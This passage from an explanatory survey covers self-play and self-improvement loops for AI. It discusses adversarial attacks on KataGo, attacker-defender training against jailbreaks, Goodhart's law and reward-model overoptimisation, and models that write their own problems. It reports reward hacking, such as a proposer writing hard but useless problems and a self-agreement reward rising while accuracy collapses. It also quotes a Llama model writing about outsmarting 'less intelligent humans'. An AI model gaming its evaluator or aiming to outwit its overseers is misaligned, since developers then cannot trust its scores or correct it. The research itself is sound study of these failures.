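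The second adversary induces KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent, though over only 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

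The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level and beats professionals. These results form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs, which weakens the objection that the attack needs long access to a frozen copy of the victim.

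KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the updated program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had practised on such positions for longer, and tried two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design that handles the board differently, and trained it from the start by self-play. New or retrained adversaries beat all three:

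| Defended program | Adversary | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, with a different trick | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
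| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New, trained outside the series | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | The same new one | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences partly worked. With enough search, the program that went through nine rounds beat every attacker it had trained against in most games, and the newly trained adversary had little success once the program searched 4,096 positions. Defending against a known attack took few resources, but what the program learned about one kind of ring did not reliably carry over to slightly different rings, although people handle all of them easily.

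Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness. A program whose only opponent shares its strengths and errors may never reach the positions that would expose those errors. The evidence is indirect. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the original network design caused the weakness, but the researchers leave open that it comes from deep learning in general. Separating the two explanations would require attacking a comparably strong Go program that had learned in another way, which neither study did.

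The rules of Go scored all of KataGo's training games correctly, so a faulty evaluator cannot explain its weakness. However, even perfect scoring provides no information about games that are never played.

### Language models against their earlier versions

Conversation has no rules that decide which of two answers wins. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) solves this by using human answers as the standard. In its method, SPIN, the previous version of a model answers questions from a dataset that already contains human answers. The new version learns to tell the previous version's answers from the human ones, then becomes the opponent that generates answers in the next round.

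The new version does this without a separate judging network. SPIN scores an answer y to a question x by how much more probable it has become:

s(y) = λ log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)],

where λ controls how strongly training discourages moving away from the old version. If y is the human answer and y′ the old model's answer, training reduces log(1 + exp(s(y′) − s(y))). Suppose λ is 1, and the new model doubles the probability of the human answer and halves that of the old model's answer. The difference in scores is then log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. Learning to recognise the human answer and learning to write like it are the same change to the weights.

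Chen and colleagues proved that the process reaches its optimum only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones. The old model's answers are then as likely as the human ones to be good, bad, long or short, so there is no systematic difference left to learn from, and the two sets' effects on the weights cancel out.

By design, SPIN can make a model as good as the human answers in its dataset, but no better. If the people who wrote the answers got 10 per cent of the questions wrong, a model at the fixed point would too. AlphaZero has no comparable ceiling, because a move that no person has ever played can still win under the rules. But SPIN's human answers stay the same from round to round, which prevents the kind of cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. SPIN is closer to careful imitation than to self-play in Go, and the opponent mainly helps identify where the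 imitation still falls short.

A model can still improve a lot before it reaches the ceiling. Chen and colleagues took a 7-billion-weight model that had already been fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues and ran SPIN on 50,000 of them. Its average score on a public leaderboard of several tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further ordinary fine-tuning on the original data left the scores unchanged or made them worse. The first round of fine-tuning had evidently not extracted everything the model could learn from the dialogues.

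### Attackers and defenders

Safety training looks more like a game, because an attacker tries to get a harmful answer out of a model and a defender tries to avoid giving one. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a request from a fixed collection, and the defender responds. A separate classifier then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

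Half of the original requests are harmless. Without them, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker therefore also scores when the defender refuses a harmless request, and it loses points if its rewriting turns a harmless request into a harmful one or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible request is safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender could average zero by always refusing, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If any request led to a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending only that request, so the pair would not be in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and KataGo is a good reason to doubt that practical self-play will.

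They tested five models of 3 to 14 billion weights. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, they compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also included ordinary fine-tuning to preserve conversational ability. The results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before training | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
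| Attacks that succeeded, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Attacks that succeeded, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |

Self-play did clearly better on two of the three sets of attacks and no better on the third, with slightly more unnecessary refusals. The largest absolute drop was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests, so that result may overstate how well the gain carries over to new kinds of request. The Llama model also became safer, but its score for following instructions fell from 24.7 to 21.4.

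Because a classifier supplied the reward, the defender might have learned to satisfy that classifier rather than to be safe. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran three automated attack methods that adapt to the model's responses, and had different judges score the outcomes. The success rates of two methods against the 14-billion-weight model fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent and from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent. The third, which works over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76 to 66 per cent. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one classifier, but the model is still fairly easy to exploit. The Go studies used a harsher test, training a new attacker against the finished system.

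Attacks were more varied when the defender trained alongside the attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86 per cent of its attempts, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) ran attacker-defender self-play at OpenAI on the scale of a large production training run and improved robustness to held-out attacks. They also found that an attacker with only one defender often narrowed to a few strategies.

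### What carries over from games

The well-matched opponent carries over best. A language model can always face a copy of itself, and as one role improves, the other has to find something new. The unlimited supply of practice carries over only partly. A model can produce any number of answers or attacks, but Liu and colleagues still needed 26,000 starting requests to keep them varied, and SPIN can learn only from questions that already have human answers. Letting the model write its own problems removes that restriction, but *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods of this kind plateau.

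The scoring used in games usually doesn't carry over to other tasks. For most conversation, developers must score a model's answers with either a fixed set of human answers or a learned judge. Most useful work also isn't a contest. The rules of Go define success as beating the opponent, but when a model helps someone plan a budget, there is no opponent whose defeat would show that the plan was good.

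A program that practises only against itself develops blind spots, in conversation as in Go, because it doesn't learn to handle situations it never creates. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different strategies, or finding ways to generate many more attacks with little computing power. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

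## Why a measure fails when it is optimised

In Go, the builders want the system to win, so the measure and the target are the same. In most other self-improvement loops, the measure only approximates the target, and the approximation tends to get worse as the loop optimises the measure. Goodhart's law, named after a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, describes this problem. In its popular form, a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

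That wording does not distinguish between three outcomes with different causes. First, the measure can overstate a real gain, which requires only that it contain some random error. Second, the target can stop rising while the measure keeps rising, which happens when high scores come to depend almost entirely on error. Third, the target can fall, which requires that candidates with higher scores be worse somewhere in the range the loop reaches.

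### A real gain, overstated

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each candidate's score M is its true quality T plus an error E. T and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The developer's real gain is therefore about 1.8.

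For n candidates, with variances v_T for quality and v_E for error, the general formulas are

expected measure = a_n · √(v_T + v_E)

expected target = a_n · v_T / √(v_T + v_E),

where a_n is the average highest of n draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000). With v_T fixed at 1, they give these values for the winner's score and its true quality:

| Variance of the error | Best of 10: score / quality | Best of 100: score / quality | Best of 10,000: score / quality |
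|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 / 1.4 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 4.3 / 3.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 / 1.1 | 3.5 / 1.8 | 5.4 / 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 / 0.7 | 5.6 / 1.1 | 8.6 / 1.7 |

When the measure is noisier, the winning candidate has a higher score but lower true quality. In every row, though, the winner's true quality rises with the number of candidates, so choosing by even a poor measure is better than choosing at random. The 99 useless changes in the calculation by Chen, Zhu and Zheng are the extreme case, where the candidates don't differ in quality and the whole apparent gain is error.

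Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart failure and note that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can discount the scores. If quality and error have equal variances, the developer should halve each score. Discounting changes which candidate wins only if some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3.0 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected quality of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 2.0, so the developer should choose the candidate with the lower score.

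Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that as the score threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality among the candidates above it shrinks towards zero, although their average quality keeps rising. The paper calls this the benign case. A measure that can't rank the ten best candidates may therefore still have been useful for finding them.

### Errors that swamp the target

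When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen. Suppose instead that scores match quality exactly, except that each candidate, whatever its quality, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a fault in the evaluator that adds a random amount between 100 and a million to its score. The expected quality of the top-scoring candidate is then 1.5 among 10 candidates and 2.3 among 100. Among 1,000 it drops to 1.2, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one candidate triggers the fault and a faulty score wins. Among 10,000 it is practically zero, the same as for a random pick.

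The fault behaves like a heavy-tailed error, whose chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential (e^(tx) · P(error > x) grows without limit for every t > 0). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if such an error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target's, strong enough selection brings the average target back to where it started. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average target instead rises without limit, provided the target has no upper bound.

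The tails can also help a loop. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, as in a search for a much faster algorithm, a measure with modest errors will still identify them. Majka and El-Mhamdi list a heavy-tailed target with a light-tailed, independent error as a case with no Goodhart failure.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the rewards mostly followed something close to a bell curve. They also searched for texts that would earn extremely high rewards, but the rewards they found were only modest. These results are fairly reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible texts, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its errors are light-tailed too.

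Even light-tailed errors can make a measure fail if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is right on average at every level of quality, but noisy for candidates with quality between −1 and 1 and exact for all others. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from these middling candidates, when they have large positive errors. Even extreme selection therefore leaves expected quality at 1 or below.

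### When a higher score means a worse result

A measure may be accurate only over the range where its designers fitted it. Suppose the quality of an answer is 4L − L²/2, where L is its length in hundreds of words, and a reward model learns from answers of 50 to 150 words. Over that range the straight line 3L + 0.375 is within 0.125 of the true quality, so the reward model may well learn the line. Quality peaks at 8 when an answer reaches 400 words, but the line gives 12.4. At 800 words quality is back to 0, and the line gives 24.4. More training answers of 50 to 150 words would barely help, because the line already fits them closely.

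Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also use answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Length can also mislead when answers are of ordinary length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length is a fair guide to quality among answers that nobody has optimised. But a model can pad its answers, which makes them longer without adding information. This is causal Goodhart, in which a measure is useful for choosing among existing answers but stops indicating quality when the answers are changed to raise it.

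Optimising a measure may also take effort away from parts of the target that it leaves out. Suppose a writer has ten hours for an essay whose quality is √a + √p, with a hours spent on accuracy and p on polish, and the grader notices only polish. With four hours on accuracy, one on polish and five unused, the quality is 3.0. Putting the unused hours into polish raises it to 4.4. After that, every extra hour of polish takes an hour from accuracy, and with all ten hours on polish the quality falls to 3.2, although the grade has risen throughout. Optimising a partial measure can improve quality while there is unused effort, so success in a loop's early rounds is weak evidence about its later ones.

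The problem may not be visible in the scores alone. In the first example, quality and error each had a variance of 1. Suppose instead that the error has a variance of 4 and a covariance with quality of −1.5, so that it tends to favour worse candidates. The scores still have a variance of 2, and the best of 100 still scores 3.5 on average. But by Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for related bell curves, expected quality now falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score, and the winner's expected quality is −0.9. Someone who checked a random sample of candidates would discover this, because score and quality move in opposite directions throughout the range. The same check would miss the 800-word answers and the exhausted hours, because those problems appear only after optimisation.

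### The curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can optimise a reward model before results on the target get worse. Human judges would have had to make a huge number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the target. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of these comparisons to serve as the measure. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score.

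They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the small reward model supplies the reward. The gold scores followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the average gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of log(p_new / p_start) over the optimised model's answers, where p_new and p_start are the probabilities of an answer under the optimised and starting models. The constants α and β depend on the optimisation method and the reward model. α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how quickly the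 returns diminish and turn negative.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 nats, or a distance d of 1.9. This distance is a natural scale because the highest of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log n). If independent noise were the only problem, the target would rise almost in proportion to d and never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall in α to noise, and the β term mainly to answers outside the reward model's training range. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and target are related, since the reward models they tested had light tails.

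The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and falls to zero when n is about 200 billion. Nobody samples that many answers, so best-of-n would normally stop long before losing the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

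Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

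The main limitation is that the gold judge is itself a model. The curves show the gap between a small model and a larger one of the same family, and the two may share errors that people would not make. The experiment could not detect any additional gap between the larger model and what people want.

Later work supports the general shape more strongly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When the target was win rates judged by GPT-4, the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

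Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In a simplified model with bell-curve rewards, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing left to exploit except error. The return on data is also very poor: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40 per cent.

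They tested how the peak gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain followed √(log M) closely and grew far more slowly than √M, but for their smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well. Their gold judge was again a model, so nobody has yet tested this rule with human preferences.

### What a loop adds

In a self-improvement loop, the evaluator may share the producer's mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers are wrong. If an independent judge passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, about 1 per cent of the answers it passes are wrong. If the judge is the same model and shares most of its misconceptions, it might pass eight in ten of the wrong answers, which raises that figure to about 8 per cent. Filtering then barely reduces the error rate, and training on the answers that pass makes the shared mistakes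 more common.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which a model wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. In one condition, each prediction received a self-agreement reward equal to the share of 16 sampled predictions that matched it. When nothing screened the programs, the reward rose to its maximum within about 200 steps while accuracy during training fell to nearly zero. Accuracy on separate test programs dropped from about 14 per cent to below 1 per cent. In Lin's collapsing runs, by contrast, the measure itself fell.

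Selection pressure also accumulates over rounds. A filter that keeps the top 1 per cent of answers has a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If each new model reproduces the filtered answers exactly and the filter then takes the top 1 per cent of those, ten rounds amount to selecting one answer in 10^20, which is 9.3 standard deviations above the original average. Real training is less efficient, but a loop can still reach answers that no one could have found by sampling from the original model, and the evaluator's designers will not have tested it on them.

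Errors compound in this way only if they persist from round to round. If a candidate scored well only because its test happened to be easy, a fresh test in the next round removes the advantage. But a judge's constant preference for long answers, or a gap in the visible tests that lets code pass them and fail hidden ones, can be exploited in every round.

Developers can retrain the evaluator on the improved model's output, which brings the new answers within its training range. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if α and β stay constant and distances add up over rounds. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, gives

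R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain is βd log k. It grows more and more slowly as k increases, and it does not change the loss from ordinary noise in α.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-weight gold judge that supplied new comparisons each time. The gap between measure and target narrowed but did not close, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. A language model that continued from its previous version overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered.

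Those experiments had a source of correct labels that the loop could not influence. If the evaluator is instead retrained on its own verdicts, retraining adds no independent correction, and the evaluator's errors can shift along with the model's.

### Staying close to the starting model

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is proportional to the KL divergence from that model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

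KL divergence is also an imperfect gauge of danger, because a model can change a great deal without affecting the measure or the target, while a small, well-aimed change can do serious damage. With heavy-tailed rewards the penalty may fail completely. Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³. If a model raises its chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, its average reward rises by about 10 points, but its KL divergence rises by only 0.15 nats. Aiming for a reward of a million once in 100,000 answers adds as much to the average and raises the divergence by only 0.0003 nats. With a bell-curve reward of standard deviation 1, even the first of these changes would require about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some model gets an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and the target need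 not improve.

Limiting the reward itself removes the heavy tail but can distort the target. If a trading program's reward has a ceiling and a floor, a large loss lowers the reward as much as a ruinous one.

Early stopping works if someone knows when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) tested a cautious stopping rule that kept the target from falling in every experiment. The rule lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer who can measure the target directly can stop at its actual peak and lose much less, but that requires an outside check.

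These remedies also conflict with the goal of continual improvement. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a system held within K nats of its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, or about 4.5 when K is 10, however many rounds it runs.

### Where the argument stops

None of this applies when the evaluator is always right about the true target, because the measure then equals the target however hard it is optimised. Goodhart's law is therefore no reason to expect every self-improvement loop to fail. The risk depends on how large the evaluator's errors are and whether the loop can find them.

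People may still choose the wrong target and end up with correct proofs that nobody wanted. The survey by Chen and colleagues likewise separates verifying results from the prior problem of choosing what is worth evaluating.

The problems must also have definite answers. In another condition of Pu and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from running each program rather than from the model's own assessment. Accuracy still fell below 1 per cent when nothing screened the programs, because the model wrote programs whose output varied from one run to the next. In a simpler language where every program had only one possible output, the same reward caused no collapse.

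## Writing one's own problems

A model gradually exhausts any fixed set of problems, so several research groups have trained models to write new ones of suitable difficulty. A proposer (called a challenger or conjecturer in some papers) writes the problems, and a solver answers them. The proposer can't be rewarded simply for defeating the solver, as a player is in Go, because it could then win every time by writing impossible problems. Much of the research in this area is about what to reward instead.

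### Code puzzles that Python marks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to write problems and to solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a short description. When it writes a program, it sees only half of the examples and the program must also work on the other half, so storing the visible answers doesn't work.

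The loop started from one program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer usually received a few earlier problems and had to write a different one. The researchers ran each proposed program twice in Python and kept it only if it finished without an error, avoided certain risky packages and gave the same output both times. Python's output then served as the correct answer.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer. To reward the proposer, the researchers have the solver try each problem several times and record the share of correct answers, r̄:

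proposer's reward = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

Read literally, this pays most for a problem that the solver gets right just once. With eight tries, that problem earns 7/8, while one that it solves four times earns only 1/2. But a very hard problem usually defeats all eight tries and earns nothing. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

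With eight tries, the formula gives 0.07 when p is 1 per cent, 0.50 when p is 50 per cent and 0.10 when p is 90 per cent. It peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26 per cent. The value is therefore highest for moderately hard problems, which give the solver the mixture of right and wrong answers that reinforcement learning needs.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion weights that had already been trained heavily on code. Its average score on standard code and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the training loop contained only code puzzles. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

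The loop never optimised for these tests, so they are a proper outside check, but it is less clear how much new ability they show. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B went from 39.8 to 46.8 with the same training, but the instruction-tuned version that Qwen's developers had already released scores 46.7. Much of the improvement may therefore come from bringing out skills that other kinds of training also bring out, as the sharpening account would predict.

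Training the proposer mattered surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver's role, the ordinary 7B model still scored 45.4. Removing earlier problems from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8. The differences are small and may partly be noise, but they suggest that most of the gain came from a varied supply of correctly marked puzzles.

The researchers also reported an "uh-oh moment", in which a Llama model trained this way wrote about wanting to outsmart "less intelligent humans". They saw this as a reason for oversight, though one passage is not enough to show that the training caused it.

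### When a majority vote supplies the answers

Most subjects have no interpreter that computes the right answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the model's own majority vote instead. They start with two copies of one base model and train them in turn. The proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

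1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|,

minus a penalty if the same batch contains many similar questions. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. The researchers then collect 8,000 questions, keep those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and train the solver with GRPO to give the majority answer.

When answers are marked by majority vote, the proposer gets the most reward where the marking is least reliable, on questions that leave the solver unsure. Running code in Python avoids this problem because its answers are as reliable for hard puzzles as for easy ones. The solver may also be split because a question is ambiguous, in which case it has nothing to learn from the question.

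To see how often the majority was right, the researchers took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the majority answers with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. The results for a model with 4 billion weights were:

| Round | Average mathematics score | Majority answers that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | not applicable |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69 |
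| 3 | 49.1 | 63 |
| 4 | 46.5 | not reported |

GPT-4o also makes mistakes, probably more of them on harder questions, so the true decline may be smaller. The questions did get harder. The solver saved after round 1 answered 59 per cent of the first set correctly but only 47 per cent of the third.

The score kept rising while the answers got worse, but nearly all of the gain came in the first round. Even questions from an untrained proposer raised the score by about 2 points. The changes in rounds 2 and 3 were small enough to be noise, and the score then dropped. Scores for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights also declined after an early peak, but stayed well above where they started. Huang and colleagues see the worsening answers as a possible limit on the method. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it, because the questions changed over the same rounds.

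Two safeguards, the penalty for similar questions and the filter on agreement, seem to matter. Without the penalty, the 4B model's mathematics score was 45.8 instead of 49.1. Without the filter, the mathematics score was 47.4, and the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, about the same as before training.

In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics despite its imperfect marking, by about 3 points with the 4B model and 1 point with an 8B model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking, because R-Zero practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code. But over a few rounds, relevant questions with some wrong answers can evidently be as useful as correctly marked questions from another subject.

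### Hard problems that teach nothing

A proof checker marks answers reliably, so any failure must come from the problems or the training. Bailey and colleagues studied this case over much longer runs than earlier work. They removed easy mathematical statements and those that seemed false, which left 3,323 written in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts only complete proofs. They then tested how many of these a prover with 7 billion weights could eventually prove.

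In each round, the solver attempts every statement eight times. The proposer takes each statement that the solver has never proved and writes a simpler, related one as a stepping stone, which the solver also attempts.

In one comparison run, the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty. After about 4 million generated texts, it was producing many more problems that the solver could sometimes prove, but these did not help with the original statements. More than 80 per cent of the new problems had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the originals, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Writing hard but unhelpful problems to earn the reward is reward hacking, even though the checker never accepted a false proof.

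In Bailey and colleagues' full method, a third role discourages such problems. This is the Guide, a frozen copy of the same model that scores each new problem:

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the unsolved statement is scored from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide score is zero, so the proposer earns nothing. Otherwise, the proposer's reward is the Guide score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer also earns nothing for problems the solver never proves or for the easiest 30 per cent of each batch. For example, a problem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy has a Guide score of 6. If the solver proves it on two of eight attempts, the proposer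 earns 6 × 0.75, or 4.5.

To compare methods beyond the length of the runs, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of statements proved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the number of texts generated, R₀ is the initial share, C_mid and B set the position and steepness of the curve, and A is the ceiling it approaches. The ceiling with the Guide was about 7 per cent higher than with the best plain reinforcement learning tested. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by only about 1.1 per cent, so the difference is probably real, although nobody can observe the ceiling.

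The full method also proved nearly 10 per cent of 1,346 statements that plain reinforcement learning had failed to prove in 4 million generations, though it had 8 million generations.

After 6.3 million generations, the 7B model had proved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion weights proves in four tries at each. The comparison is uneven, because by then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and trained on its successes, and its total counts everything it proved at any point. A long training run can therefore make up for size on a chosen set of problems, but this comparison does not test whether the small model would also do better on statements it had never seen.

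The Guide accounted for only part of the advantage. Without it, the fitted ceiling was 65.5 per cent instead of 67.1, a gap not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit. Showing the proposer an unsolved statement seems to have mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both that statement and the Guide, the method did no better than plain reinforcement learning. A proposer that saw the unsolved statements but was never trained did better, though the solver soon mastered the range of problems it wrote.

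People also shaped the "self-guidance". Before the main experiment, the researchers did a long trial run, identified faults in the problems it produced and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give problems with those faults lower scores. The scoring rule all but forbids long chains of "or", so their rarity in the guided run is unsurprising. The number of statements proved is better evidence, because the Lean checker decides it. The Guide can't adapt if the proposer starts writing problems with a fault that nobody saw in the trial, and Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to need a Guide that learns.

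The solver can also stall the proposer's training. With another common training method, the solver soon gave almost the same answer every time, so it proved each problem on nearly all attempts or on none. The proposer then received almost no reward and stopped learning.

### Do admission rules matter more than rewards?

A Lean problem has to be a well-formed statement before anyone can check a proof of it. A Python program can run without error and still have no single correct output, for instance if it prints a set whose order changes between runs. Pu and colleagues, whose experiment on collapse came up earlier, compared the effects of screening out such programs and changing the rewards.

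Their gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver earns its reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other answers. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, which they measure against either the real output or the output that the proposer claims. They tried seven combinations, first in Python and then in a small language with 15 operators, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. The final accuracy on test problems, in per cent, was:

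| Gate | Standard for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Real output | Self-agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Self-agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Real output | Self-agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
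| Off | Proposer's claim | Self-agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

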